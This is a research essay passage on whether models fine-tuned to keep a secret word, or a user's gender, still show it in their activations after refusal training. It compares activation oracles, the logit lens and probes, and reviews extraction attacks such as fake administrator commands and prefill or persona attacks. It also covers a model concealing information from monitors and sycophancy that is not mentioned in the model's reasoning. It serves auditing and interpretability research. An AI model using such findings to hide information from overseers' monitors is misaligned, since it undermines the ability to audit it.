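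The share of ordinary text in the training data can matter even more. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random web pages. Although the pages were unrelated to the fine-tuning, 20% to 80% of the top words read from the differences were relevant to its topic. For models taught false facts from 40,000 documents, adding a tenth as much unrelated text to the training data made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, an automated auditor did no better on average than naming the general topic.

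Dilution also made some models learn the false facts less well, as did training on fewer documents. So if the hardened version of a secret-keeping model has more ordinary chat in its training data, its secret may become less readable through dilution alone. Bersia and Gaintseva trained every version of their models both with no ordinary chat and with half ordinary chat, so versions can be compared at the same share.

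The prompts should also match. A model can refuse without representing its secret word, so reading one model while it gives hints and the other while it refuses compares two different tasks.

Even with identical prompts, the models may write different things. When asked for a hint, an unhardened model describes the moon, while a hardened one may decline. A reader that picks up clues from the reply will then do better on the unhardened model. To remove this difference, Bersia and Gaintseva included a condition in which they followed the request for a hint with a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand.", and ran every model over the same text. Any difference between the models' activations must then come from their weights. But because the models did not choose these replies, a reader may miss processing that occurs only when a model composes a hint.

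The alternative is to let the replies differ and subtract what they give away. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended usable information for this purpose. With a baseline $B$, here the visible text, the quantity is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,X)$$

In practice this takes two probes, one that receives only the baseline and one that receives both the baseline and the activations. The difference between their scores measures what the activations add. Comparing a text-only probe with an activations-only probe would be simpler but can mislead. If the text reveals the easy words and the activations reveal only the hard ones, the activations-only probe may score lower even though the activations contain information the text lacks. Cywiński and colleagues compared an auditor given only hints with the same auditor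 given hints and logit-lens words, which is the form of comparison that Hewitt and colleagues recommend.

Finally, the models should be matched on how strongly they use their secret, because hardening may erase part of the knowledge as well as hide it. Forced-choice questions, like the two-option ones that Cywiński and colleagues used for the gender models, would be less affected by refusals than a test of hint quality.

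### Recognising the model instead of the secret

A probe may also succeed by recognising particular fine-tuned models, as Bersia and Gaintseva warn about their own probes. The formula for usable information cannot detect this, because a model's identity does predict its secret.

The remedy is to train several models independently for each word and test the probe only on models absent from its training data. In a further check, Bersia and Gaintseva came closer to this by training probes on one version of the models and testing them on other versions. They report that the probes transferred. This makes pure recognition less likely, but the refusing versions' training data included hint conversations like those used for the hinting versions, so models with the same word may share more than the word. A base oracle or the logit lens can't rely on recognition, because neither has learned from labelled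 secret-keeping models.

### Guessing from the text

An oracle can also take a different shortcut, which *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls text inversion. It can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any language model would after reading it. Activations contain a great deal of information about nearby words, and most of an oracle's training consists of predicting those words. The answer may be right and still add nothing to what an auditor could learn from the transcript.

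Li and colleagues had shown how large this effect can be in older readers of the same kind. They asked questions such as which currency a country uses, and gave one copy of Llama 3.1 8B the activations and another only the text. Both averaged 64% accuracy. They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations. Answers based only on its reconstruction were about as accurate as the activation reader's on most of the tasks.

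Jakkli and colleagues tested oracles for Qwen3 32B by keeping the words fixed while changing the model's situation. They wrote 25 problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a crucial fact, and found 54 phrases in the model's reasoning that gave no sign of which version it had received. They then inserted the exact words from the complete version into its reasoning about the incomplete one. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and never identified the missing fact. The oracle failed to detect the difference, but Jakkli and colleagues did not run a probe on these phrases, so the activations there may have contained little to detect.

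They did use a probe in a test for sycophancy, in which the model changed its answer to suit a user's stated preference without mentioning the preference in its reasoning. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sycophantic reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. The oracle reached at most 0.60 and the probe 0.77, though the probe's score is inflated because they tested it on its own training data.

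Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute the oracle's poor result largely to calibration, because oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUC of 0.83. This is a good reason to use those scores instead of the written answers. However, the tendency to answer "No" explains the earlier result only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUC from yes/no answers, since it wouldn't affect an AUC based on the underlying scores.

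An oracle can also answer without using the activations. Jakkli and colleagues asked about politically sensitive facts that Chinese models had denied, and the oracle did as well or better without activations. The oracle, a fine-tuned Qwen model, already knew the facts. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of their work, recommends that every evaluation include a run without activations. In a related check, Denamganaï gives the evaluator evidence from the wrong example and counts only how much the correct evidence improves on that score.

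The text alone cannot explain some results. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it answered correctly and specifically in about 10% of 2,300 cases. About half of those cases remained after they removed the ones a language model could answer from the preceding text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a broader advantage. Qwen3-8B inferred facts about a document, such as the native language of an essay's author, from either the document or the autoencoder's explanations of a few of its activations. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

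Secret-word models allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the same text through models with different secrets. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* with four base models, training a separate version of each to hide "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts demanded the secret but contained none of the three words. The explanations named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of the prompts' token positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Guessing from the text would have produced the same answers for all three versions. The verbalizers had learned only from the original models, so they could not have been recognising the fine-tuned ones either. Bersia and Gaintseva's base oracle also recovered words from hinting models when every model had the same neutral reply.

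Text guessing is not a plausible explanation for these models, but the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves on all text still are a plausible one, and oracles seem well suited to detecting them. When Jakkli and colleagues added a faint "pirate" vector to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before the model's writing changed. A model trained on little besides its secret word may similarly carry a trace of that word in nearly every activation. An oracle that easily reads the secret from such a model could do much worse on one that represents its secret only while using it.

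## The argument that a concealed secret must stay readable

Measuring readability before and after hardening takes many carefully matched models. There is an argument that the result is predictable without them. It has three premises:

1. A model must represent its secret in its activations in order to use it.
2. Hardening trains only the text that the model outputs, so it puts no pressure on the activations.
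3. The easiest way to change that text is to suppress the secret word in the last few layers.

If all of this is true, the layers before the suppression stay as readable as they ever were, however well the model resists questioning.

Cywiński and colleagues give the claim about representation as their reason for examining activations. They don't extend it to more heavily hardened models. Doing so would also require the other two premises.

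The conclusion is certain if hardening changes only a model's last layers, because an activation depends only on the text so far and the layers below it. If hardening changed only layers 38 to 42 of a 42-layer model, every activation up to layer 37 would be the same on identical text, and every reader would do exactly as well there as before. Whether the conclusion holds in practice depends on how closely real hardening resembles this case.

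### A toy network

A small invented network shows what else could happen. One number in its middle layer, the strength $s$, measures how active the secret word is. Later layers turn that number into a score for the word:

$$\text{score} = 2 + 4\max(0,\,s-0.5) - u$$

Every common noun gets the 2. Strengths of up to 0.5 add nothing, because weak signals have no effect on the later layers. The last layer can subtract an amount $u$. Before hardening, a hostile question produces $s=2$ and $u=0$, so the secret word scores 8. The only competing word is the first word of a refusal, which always scores 5. Because the secret word leads by 3, the model states the secret about 95% of the time.

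Suppose that hardening lowers the score to 2, so that the model states the secret only 5% of the time. Hardening could do this in at least three ways. Late suppression sets $u$ to 6 and leaves $s$ unchanged. A gate detects hostile questions and sets $s$ to 0 for them, but leaves it at 2 when the user wants a hint. A general reduction lowers $s$ to 0.5 on every prompt.

| Change to the network | Score on a hostile question | Strength on a hostile question | Strength on a request for a hint |
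|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Late suppression | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gate | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| General reduction | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Models can resist extraction equally well and still differ in how readable the secret is internally. An attacker who sees only the replies to hostile questions can't tell the hardened versions apart, but a reader of the middle layer can. Suppose the reader's measurements of $s$ have a standard deviation of 0.5, and it has to distinguish a model with the secret from one without. On hostile questions, its AUC would be 0.998 for late suppression, 0.76 for the general reduction and 0.5 (chance) for the gate.

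Asking the gated version for a hint makes the secret fully readable again. No similar request restores readability after the general reduction, but in that version the later layers no longer use the secret and the model can no longer give good hints. A test of whether the model still uses its secret would therefore detect the change.

### Refusing without recalling the secret

The claim that a model has to represent a secret in order to use it is hard to dispute, with one possible exception. The "female" model might have learned hundreds of separate habits, such as recommending more iron and expecting the user to spend longer choosing clothes, without representing that the user is a woman. But the gender models did well on Cywiński and colleagues' two-option questions, including some that had little to do with the advice in the training examples, such as which sex chromosomes the user has.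 In the first Taboo study, Cywiński and colleagues also found a sparse-autoencoder feature for the secret word "smile" that was strongly active on several tokens while the model gave hints.

But a model can refuse to state a secret without using it. In the sample refusals that Cywiński and colleagues print from the Taboo training data, the assistant apologises, says that it can't reveal the word and offers to give a clue. Those sentences would be the same whether the word was "gold" or "moon". A model can therefore learn to produce them without recalling the word, and recalling it would not lower the training loss.

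The results from the October study fit this well. When users asked for a hint, tokens from the logit lens doubled the small auditor's success to 84%, and the control with the original model showed that fine-tuning had put the secret in the activations. When users demanded the word instead, the best activation-based method raised the auditor's score only from about 1% to 4%.

Cywiński and colleagues read the same layer in both cases, at the marker tokens that open the assistant's turn. Those tokens come before any hint or refusal in the reply, so any difference in the model's activations must have come from the prompt. The ten replies sampled for each prompt therefore share one reading. The thousand trials on direct demands contain only a hundred different sets of activations per model, so the 4% is less precise than it would be with a thousand independent trials.

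The drop from 84% to 4% overstates how much the activations changed. When the model gave a hint, the auditor could use it to pick the right word out of 100 candidates, but when the model refused a direct demand, the auditor had only the candidates. The secret word may often have been on the list without the auditor choosing it. The base oracle scored higher on refusing models (21%), which suggests that the tools were responsible for part of the failure. Cywiński and colleagues explain the drop by saying that the secret is represented in only a fraction of the refusals. In one refusal that they print, chosen for clarity, "gold" is at the top of the logit-lens list, with Turkish and Chinese words for gold further down. So the model can refuse without representing its secret, but the secret is still represented in some refusals.

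Direct demands did much less to protect the other two kinds of secret. With activations, the auditor scored 52% on the encoded instruction and 87% on the user's gender, well above its scores without them. This is probably because the encoded instruction is in the prompt itself, and a question like "what is my gender?" mentions gender. The researchers read the activations at the instruction's tokens and at words like "my". Only the Taboo model has to retrieve its secret from its weights without a cue from the prompt.

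Cywiński and colleagues asked the gender model ordinary questions on topics where gender rarely matters, such as posture at a desk. Most activation-based methods still helped across the three families. The same methods did not help when applied to the original models, apart from a small benefit on the encoded instruction, which Llama can partly decode anyway. One method sometimes misled the auditor about gender because the tokens closest to the activations could include words for both sexes.

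### Stored and active secrets

This suggests distinguishing two senses in which a model has a secret. A secret is stored if the weights enable the model to use it on some prompt. It is active on a particular prompt if it is present in the activations, so that a model with a different secret would have different activations on that prompt. A reader can only find an active secret. Because a model must represent a secret to use it, the secret is active whenever the model uses it, but this doesn't determine how active it is the rest of the time.

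In the first Taboo study, Cywiński and colleagues prefilled the model's reply with openings such as "My secret word is". The model then produced the word in 2% of attempts when the user prompt was empty, and in 57.5% after three turns of the guessing game. Playing the game may have activated a stored secret, or the model may just have worked out the word from its own hints earlier in the conversation. The second explanation is plausible because a separate model, Gemma 3 12B, guessed the word from hints alone 54.5% of the time. Distinguishing these explanations would require giving the same conversation and prefill to a model with no secret.

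How often a stored secret is active depends heavily on the training data. The Taboo models in the earlier draft of the October study were trained without ordinary chat and were unrealistically easy to read. After Cywiński and colleagues mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, the secret word became almost unreadable inside the models when a prompt directly demanded it.

In the earlier draft, much of the success in reading the word inside the models came from narrow training, which had made the word active on prompts that didn't call for it. To someone who had read only that draft, the results would have seemed good evidence for the whole argument. The models would not say the word, yet it was easy to read inside them, as if they concealed it only at the output and left it intact earlier in the computation.

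### What training on text can change

The second premise is accurate as a description. Supervised training, preference training and reinforcement learning, as used for hardening, all score the text the model writes. Training a model against an activation monitor, a tool that checks the model's activations for particular information, can hide that information from the monitor, but hardening against prompts doesn't directly push the model to do this.

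A secret will not necessarily stay in the activations just because training does not aim to remove it. Its usefulness keeps it there. Training on hint conversations rewards the model for having the word active when a user wants a clue, which protects it on those prompts. On hostile questions, the desired reply is the same for every word, so training neither rewards nor penalizes recalling it, and other effects of the update can determine whether the model does.

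A loss on text has many other effects, because its error signal runs back from the output through the whole network and can change any layer whose weights are free to adjust. The ordinary chat in the October study illustrates this best. Those conversations trained the models on text alone, with no penalty for readable activations, and had nothing to do with secrets, but the secret word still became harder to read.

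One plausible explanation is that a model with "gold" active on every prompt is slightly worse at predicting ordinary conversation, because the word shifts its predictions toward metals and medals. Training would therefore push the model to keep the word inactive except when someone is playing the game. If so, a hardening run that mixes refusals with ordinary chat, as a careful one would, applies the same indirect pressure. But Cywiński and colleagues compared training mixtures, not degrees of hardening, so their result can't show how much of this pressure comes from the refusals themselves.

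### Where the suppression happens

The remaining premise, that late suppression is the easiest change to make, has some intuitive appeal. Each layer adds its update to a running total, so a late layer only has to add a vector that lowers the score of one token. The earlier layers' processing of the word, including for hints, doesn't have to change.

Training may not find this solution first. In the toy network, lowering the strength $s$ by one unit lowers the word's score by 4, while raising $u$ by one unit lowers it by only 1. Gradient descent changes each quantity in proportion to its effect on the loss, so $s$ falls four times as fast as $u$ rises. Starting from $s=2$ and $u=0$, the score reaches 2 when $s\approx0.59$ and $u\approx0.35$. Nearly all of this drop comes from the fall in $s$, in the middle of the network, and the reader's signal has shrunk by 70%.

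The 4 is arbitrary, and a network in which the last layer had more effect on the output would behave the other way round. The result also depends on the training data. If the mix includes hint conversations, which need $s$ to stay at 2, training has to leave $s$ unchanged on those prompts, and it can then use late suppression or a gate. The model already has most of what a gate requires, because it has to recognise hostile questions in order to refuse them.

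The most direct evidence of late suppression in trained secrets is a single logit-lens plot by Cywiński and colleagues for the "smile" model. The word's probability peaks at around layers 30 to 37 of 42, but the model never outputs it. This is the pattern late suppression should produce, with the word becoming a leading candidate and then falling in probability over the last few layers.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, though. The word was readable only in a band of about eight layers near the end, not in every layer before the suppression. The peaks often came at tokens such as "a" and "the", where a noun would follow. A model with no training in concealment might also have a relevant noun in its late layers and then output a different word, and the study has no comparison with a model that just had "smile" in its prompt. The lens's low success rate over all 20 words also means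 that many of the other models can't have shown such a clean peak. And because these models had no refusals in their training, the plot shows only what happens when a model talks around its word, which requires the word to be active anyway.

The October study also tested whether random noise in the activations might disrupt a separate mechanism that stops the model from saying the word, so that the model reveals it. Cywiński and colleagues added noise at one layer at a time, trying many layers and noise levels for each of their three families. By itself, the noise did not significantly improve the auditor's guesses. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a fragile mechanism suppresses an intact secret, because noise strong enough to break the mechanism may also damage the secret.

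### Forbidden concepts and forceful instructions

Several studies from 2026 examined how models respond when a prompt tells them to avoid something. Because the instruction comes from the prompt rather than from training, these studies bear on hardening only by analogy. They are useful because they test how a model conceals something it demonstrably has access to.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, gave Llama 3.1 8B tasks such as describing an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. They trained linear probes to detect each of 17 concepts at every layer, and excluded replies in which the model used the forbidden word. For comparison, they asked for the concept in some prompts and did not mention it in others.

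At the last token, the probes detected the forbidden concept best in the first few layers. At layer 3 their average output was 0.67, compared with 0.39 when the prompt didn't bring the concept up. The difference shrank in deeper layers. When the prompt asked for the concept, it stayed detectable through the middle and later layers. The forbidden concept's signal faded long before the output, which isn't what late suppression predicts. An auditor reading that token in the middle of the network would have found much less than one reading near the beginning.

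When Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged the activations over all tokens, the forbidden concept stayed detectable through nearly the whole network, almost as strongly as when the prompt asked for it. At layer 1 the probes' average output was 0.79, compared with 0.16 without the concept. But the prompt contains the words "white bear", and a probe at layer 1 mostly detects those words. So they also forbade concepts by description, as in "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", and the probes still responded. Such a description nearly names the animal, so the concept is not a secret that the model had to recall.

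Using these descriptions, Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the work on Llama, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In all three models, the forbidden concept was harder to detect in the middle layers than near the beginning or end. The dip was modest, between 0.04 and 0.14 on the probes' scale of 0 to 1, but it occurred in the layers where an auditor following the argument would look.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. On average, the models attended slightly less to the concept's tokens when the concept was forbidden than when it was requested. A few attention heads in the middle layers did the reverse. These heads might be checking the reply against the forbidden concept, but the researchers did not intervene on them, so this is a guess.

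Two other studies measured only the models' text. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in the prompt and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. When the prompt said not to mention or hint at it, a second copy of the model could usually tell which of two stories had been written with the word in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

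Holtzman and West then told the models to avoid every theme and image connected with the word. For Opus, the guesser's accuracy fell to 25%. This is well below chance, so the stories still carried information about the word, and reversing the guesser's answers would recover it. When the word was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety. The stronger instruction did make the word much harder to name outright. Across seven models, correct names fell from 45 in 210 attempts to 2.

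Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, found a similar effect with numbers. They put a secret number in the prompt, gave the model harmless tasks such as listing random numbers, and trained a small language model to infer the secret from the replies. They measured how strongly a model avoided its secret by

$$\text{suppression} = 1-\frac{P(\text{secret})}{P_{\text{uniform}}}$$

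where $P(\text{secret})$ is how often the secret turns up among the numbers of that length that the model writes, and $P_{\text{uniform}}$ is how often it would turn up by chance. A model that never writes the secret scores 1. One that treats it like any other number scores 0.

On Claude Opus 4.6, a one-line request to keep the number private produced almost no suppression, and the decoder got 5% of the digits right, no better than chance. A long, emphatic confidentiality policy produced the most suppression, and the decoder got 64% right. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro suppressed the number almost completely whatever the wording. When the prompt contained several numbers of the same length, the decoder could recover only the protected one. Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a model reveals the number by avoiding it.

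These results support part of the argument. A model has to take the secret into account while it writes in order to steer a whole story away from patience or leave one number out of a list. Stronger concealment of this kind seems to make the secret more active. However, neither study examined activations, so the results can't show which layers are involved or whether a reader would find the secret in them.

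A secret can also be readable inside a model without detectably influencing its text. Ramnauth and Scassellati could detect forbidden concepts in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Holtzman and West's experiment, that model's stories contained no detectable trace of the secret. Llama 3.3 70B's stories did contain one, and the guesser was right 84% of the time.

A secret in the prompt is also easier, in one respect, to read from the model's internals than a trained one. Its tokens stay in the model's input, where attention can reach them at every step and a probe can find them whether or not the model is using them. A trained secret has no such tokens, so there may be nothing for a probe to find unless something in the prompt leads the model to recall it.

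Even when a secret is in the prompt, it may not affect a reply that doesn't require it. When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke instead of a story, the guesser did no better than chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The model can likewise produce a stock refusal word for word without using the secret.

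## Hinting and refusing versions of the same secret-keeper compared

The most direct way to test whether refusal training hides a secret from readers is to train the same word into two models and teach only one of them to refuse. Bersia and Gaintseva did this with Qwen3-8B. They discuss the comparison only briefly because it was groundwork for their main subject, oracles trained on the secret-keepers themselves. The averages below come from the results for each model in their appendices.

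The secret words were "book", "flag", "leaf", "moon" and "wave". For each word, a cooperative model was trained on conversations in which the assistant gives clues but never writes the word. A strict model was trained on the same kind of conversations, plus refusals of attempts to extract the word and control examples meant to stop it from refusing unrelated requests. Each version had two variants, one trained only on this material and one trained on a mixture of this material and an equal share of ordinary chat. This made four models per word and 20 in all, each from a single training run.

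Every model received the same five sets of 100 prompts. Hint requests ask for a clue. Extraction attempts use fake debugging messages, mock administrator commands and claims that the game is over to trick the model into stating the word. "Think of it" prompts tell the model to picture the word without revealing it. In the fixed-text condition, the user asks for a hint and the researchers supply a neutral reply such as "Okay, got it." Off-topic prompts are questions like "What is 15 times 27?" Each model answered every prompt three times, except in the fixed-text condition.

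### How the two versions behave

The table gives the percentage of replies that state the word and the percentage that refuse, averaged over the five words.

| Training data | Prompt | Cooperative: states word | Cooperative: refuses | Strict: states word | Strict: refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret-word data only | Hint request | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 23 |
| | "Think of it" | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 54 |
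| | Extraction attempt | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 92 |
| Half ordinary chat | Hint request | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 36 |
| | "Think of it" | 0.7 | 11 | 0.2 | 63 |
| | Extraction attempt | 1.6 | 8.7 | 0 | 94 |

On these averages, the strict models are more resistant to disclosure, but the cooperative models rarely disclosed the word either. The cooperative models trained only on secret-word data stated it in about 13 of 1,530 replies to extraction attempts, while the strict ones never stated it.

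The models differ mainly in what they write instead of the secret. When given a fake administrator command, a cooperative model usually continues the game with a clue or some other harmless reply, while a strict model refuses more than nine times in ten. The study therefore varies how the models conceal the secret far more than how often they disclose it, so it only partly tests what hardening does.

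Bersia and Gaintseva attacked the models only with ordinary user messages and report no prefill or persona attacks. Those attacks exposed the secrets of two of the three model families that Cywiński and colleagues trained, even though those models also refused direct questions. A 92% refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to what a strict model would do if an attacker wrote the first words of its reply.

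### What the base oracle recovered

For each reply, Bersia and Gaintseva took the activations at layer 18 of 36, gave them to a base oracle and asked it, "What is the secret word in this text?" They counted an answer as a success if it contained the word. The table shows the percentage of successes, again averaged over the five words.

| Prompt | Cooperative, secret-word data only | Strict, secret-word data only | Cooperative, half chat | Strict, half chat |
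|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint request | 94 | 44 | 78 | 42 |
| "Think of it" | 82 | 20 | 48 | 18 |
| Fixed neutral text | 68 | 2 | 84 | 3 |
| Extraction attempt | 74 | 0 | 40 | 1 |

The oracle did worse on the strict model in all 40 comparisons behind this table (five words, four kinds of prompt, two mixtures). It never named the word on off-topic prompts, so it wasn't just guessing popular secret words.

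The row for extraction attempts is the most dramatic but the least informative about concealment. The cooperative model usually responds to these attempts by continuing the guessing game, while the strict model apologizes. An oracle that only reconstructs the text can get "moon" from a clue about the night sky, but not from "I can't share that". *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In one test, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning to change why it was about to backtrack, but left the tokens that the oracle read unchanged. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its explanation, it was repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

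The fall from 74% to 0% mostly confirms that a model can refuse without using the secret. The oracle's uncertainty fits this too. Bersia and Gaintseva measured the entropy of its answer, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible words. The average was 2.6 nats for cooperative models under extraction attempts, equivalent to an even choice among about 13 words. For strict models it was 5.7 nats, equivalent to about 300 words and almost exactly what the oracle produced on questions about arithmetic. The oracle had no clear favorite among the words, and it seems to have found nothing that pointed to one.

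They take a more hopeful view because the right word still ranks far above chance in the oracle's output when the strict models refuse, but this is slim evidence that those models have the word active at all. The median rank was 193 for "book" and 73 for "moon" in a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. But an oracle asked for a secret word will rank short common nouns highly whatever activations it receives. Off-topic prompts show the size of this effect, with ranks of 400 for "book" and 237 for "moon". "Leaf" and "wave" ranked lower on extraction attempts than on off-topic prompts.

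Hint requests give a better comparison because the strict models usually don't refuse them. With secret-word data only, 77% of the replies are not refusals, and most of these are presumably clues. If all the non-refusals were as readable as the cooperative models' replies and the refusals yielded nothing, the oracle would succeed on about 72% of all replies ($0.77 \times 94$), but it succeeded on 44%. When half the data is ordinary chat, the same calculation predicts about 50%, and the oracle succeeded on 42%. Refusals therefore explain only part of the loss. The rest could come from weaker activation of the word or from vaguer clues, and these can't be separated without a score for clue quality.

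Even so, the secret word ranks high in the oracle's output when a strict model is asked for a hint. Its median rank was between first and fifth for all five words with secret-word data only, and between first and eighth with chat added. An auditor who looked at the oracle's ten most probable words would find the secret in at least half of the replies. An auditor could also collect several hundred hints and take the oracle's most frequent answer. Since the oracle is right 44% of the time, that answer would probably be the secret, unless the wrong answers also cluster on one word.

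Near misses don't change much. Bersia and Gaintseva had Claude Sonnet grade 25 oracle answers for each model and kind of prompt, and it also gave credit for close associates such as "banner" for "flag". For hints from strict models trained only on secret-word data, this raised the average from 37% to 42%. (The 37% is lower than the 44% in the table because it comes from the small graded sample.)

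### The same words from every model

In the fixed-text condition, every model processes the same request for a hint and the same uninformative replies, such as "I understand." An oracle that only reconstructed the text would therefore give the same answer for all 20 models.

With secret-word data only, the oracle named the word 98% of the time for the cooperative "book" model and 9% for the strict one. It never named the word for the other four strict models. With chat added, the cooperative models were even easier to read, at 84% on average, while the strict ones stayed at 3%. Differences in what the models wrote cannot explain this gap, which is the study's best evidence that something about refusal training makes a secret harder to read.

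This also counts against the simplest form of the argument that a concealed secret must stay readable, which assumes that refusal training changes only the last few layers. The hinting and refusing versions must differ somewhere in the first half of the network, in a way that affects this reader.

Extra training alone is an unlikely cause. The strict models had more varied data than the cooperative ones, and any further fine-tuning might shift activations away from what an oracle can handle. But the cooperative models trained on half ordinary chat provide a rough control. For a pair of words hidden in the same model, Bersia and Gaintseva describe the mixture as all 4,800 secret-word conversations plus 4,800 ordinary ones, each seen once. If they built the single-word mixtures the same way, these models trained for about twice as many steps, and the extra steps were unrelated to the secret.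 Recovery on fixed text rose from 68% to 84%. It isn't clear why, but dilution and longer training evidently don't have to lower recovery.

Another possibility is that the two versions predict different continuations of the same phrase. Once a cooperative model has written "I understand." after a request for a hint, all that remains is to give the hint, so it may already have the word active. For a strict model, "I understand." could just as well be the start of "I understand, but I can't reveal it". If so, refusal training has made the word's activation depend on whether a clue is coming, like the gate in the toy network, and the fixed reply leaves the gate closed. That would also explain why the same models are much more readable when they write their own hints.

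An easy check would be to replace the neutral reply with the opening of a clue that fits any noun, such as "Here is a hint: you might have seen one", and run all the models on it. If recovery from the strict models jumped, the loss would depend on the situation, and an auditor could avoid it by choosing a better text. If recovery stayed near zero, the word would be harder to read even when the model is about to use it.

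The strict models left a faint trace of the secret word despite the near-zero success rate. For all ten, the correct word ranked higher in the oracle's output on fixed text than on off-topic prompts. With secret-word data only, "leaf" had a median rank of 230 compared with 2,513, and "wave" had 58 compared with 293. The oracle gave "book" an average probability of 1.8%, about 55 times its probability on off-topic prompts. The two conditions use different texts, so part of the difference may come from the user's request mentioning a secret word. A stricter baseline would be the probability the oracle gives "leaf" when it reads the "moon" model on the same text.

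Two details of the condition affect how reliable its percentages are, but neither comes close to explaining a drop of more than 60 points. First, the researchers stored three copies of each neutral reply to match the other conditions, but identical text gives identical activations, so each percentage is based on 100 separate cases, not 300. Second, the scoring records a 1% disclosure rate for all four "moon" models on text that the researchers wrote themselves, presumably because one of the 100 neutral phrases contains the letters "moon".

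### What the logit lens finds

The logit lens results are different, and in places almost the opposite. Bersia and Gaintseva found that raw activations at layer 18 mostly reflected features shared by all replies, so they applied the lens to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models. They averaged a fine-tuned model's activations over 200 captures, subtracted the original model's average on matching prompts, and passed the result through the output matrix. This ranks all 151,936 tokens by how strongly fine-tuning pushed the activations towards them. The table shows the median rank across the five secret words, with large ranks given in thousands (k). A lower rank means the secret is easier to read, and chance is around 75k to 79k.

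| Prompt | Cooperative, secret-word data only | Strict, secret-word data only | Cooperative, half chat | Strict, half chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint request | 6 | 20 | 8 | 39 |
| "Think of it" | 10 | 2.4k | 42 | 4.3k |
| Fixed neutral text | 2.5k | 5.5k | 16k | 5.3k |
| Extraction attempt | 22 | 76k | 266 | 73k |
| Off-topic question | 734 | 51k | 38k | 41k |

On hint requests, the secret is not consistently harder to read in the strict models. With secret-word data only, their ranks are better than the hinting models' for "book", "flag" and "wave" and worse for "leaf" and "moon". With chat data added, ranks are worse for four of the five words, but only "leaf" falls far, from 8th to 1,615th. The other secrets are about as readable through this lens as in the hinting models, which also shows that the strict models have not forgotten them.

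The text of the replies may again be part of the reason. The original model has no secret and writes different replies, so the difference between the two averages partly reflects the subject of the clues. A description of tides and night skies will push the average towards "moon" in either version.

The strict models are at chance on extraction attempts, which agrees with the oracle. "Leaf" ranks about 142,000 in one mixture and 144,000 in the other, close to the bottom of the vocabulary. Refusing may push the activations away from the secret word, in which case the bottom of the list would be as revealing as the top, or apologies may push every model away from words like "leaf". The second explanation seems likelier because none of the other words shows the same pattern in both mixtures, but the ranks of "leaf" in the other strict models would settle it.

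In the fixed-text row, the oracle lost almost all of its accuracy between the cooperative and strict versions, while the lens ranks the secret word higher in the strict model for six of the ten pairs. In the strict models trained only on secret-word data, four of the five words are in the top 5% of the vocabulary. The exception is "book", the word that the oracle recovered best. In the cooperative "book" model, where the oracle succeeded 98% of the time, the lens ranks the word around 98,000th, which is worse than chance.

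The oracle and the lens evidently use different information. The lens detects a consistent push along the directions that the output matrix assigns to words, and averaging many captures reveals a push too small to show up in any single reply. The oracle works from one reply at a time but can use encodings that don't line up with the output vocabulary. By the definitions used here, the secret on fixed text is clearly less readable for the oracle, with no consistent change for the lens. But the lens already read the cooperative models poorly on this text, so the lack of a decline in its performance is weak evidence that the secret stayed equally readable.

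Its off-topic results are more useful. A cooperative model trained only on secret-word data shows a trace of its word even in answers about arithmetic, with a median rank of 734. Adding ordinary chat removes nearly all of this trace, as expected from the earlier work on narrow fine-tuning. The strict version's extra data also removes it, even without the chat, perhaps because the control examples on unrelated requests have the same effect as ordinary conversation. Losing this background trace of narrow training does not seem enough to explain why the oracle failed on the strict models, because the cooperative models with half chat have lost it too, and the oracle reads them best of all on fixed text.

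### What the probes can't tell

Linear probing apparently showed no loss of readability. Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes at three layers, for each kind of prompt, to classify activations as one of the five words or "no secret". The lowest accuracy was 98.3%, on off-topic questions, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Every probe scored 100% on fixed text.

The reported probe scores combine the cooperative and strict models, but the combined score is high enough to put a lower bound on accuracy for the strict models. On extraction attempts at layer 18, combined accuracy was 99.9%, or about two errors in 2,100 examples. About 1,000 of those examples came from strict models. Even if both errors were among them, the probe was right on 99.8% of the strict examples, in the same condition where the oracle recovered nothing.

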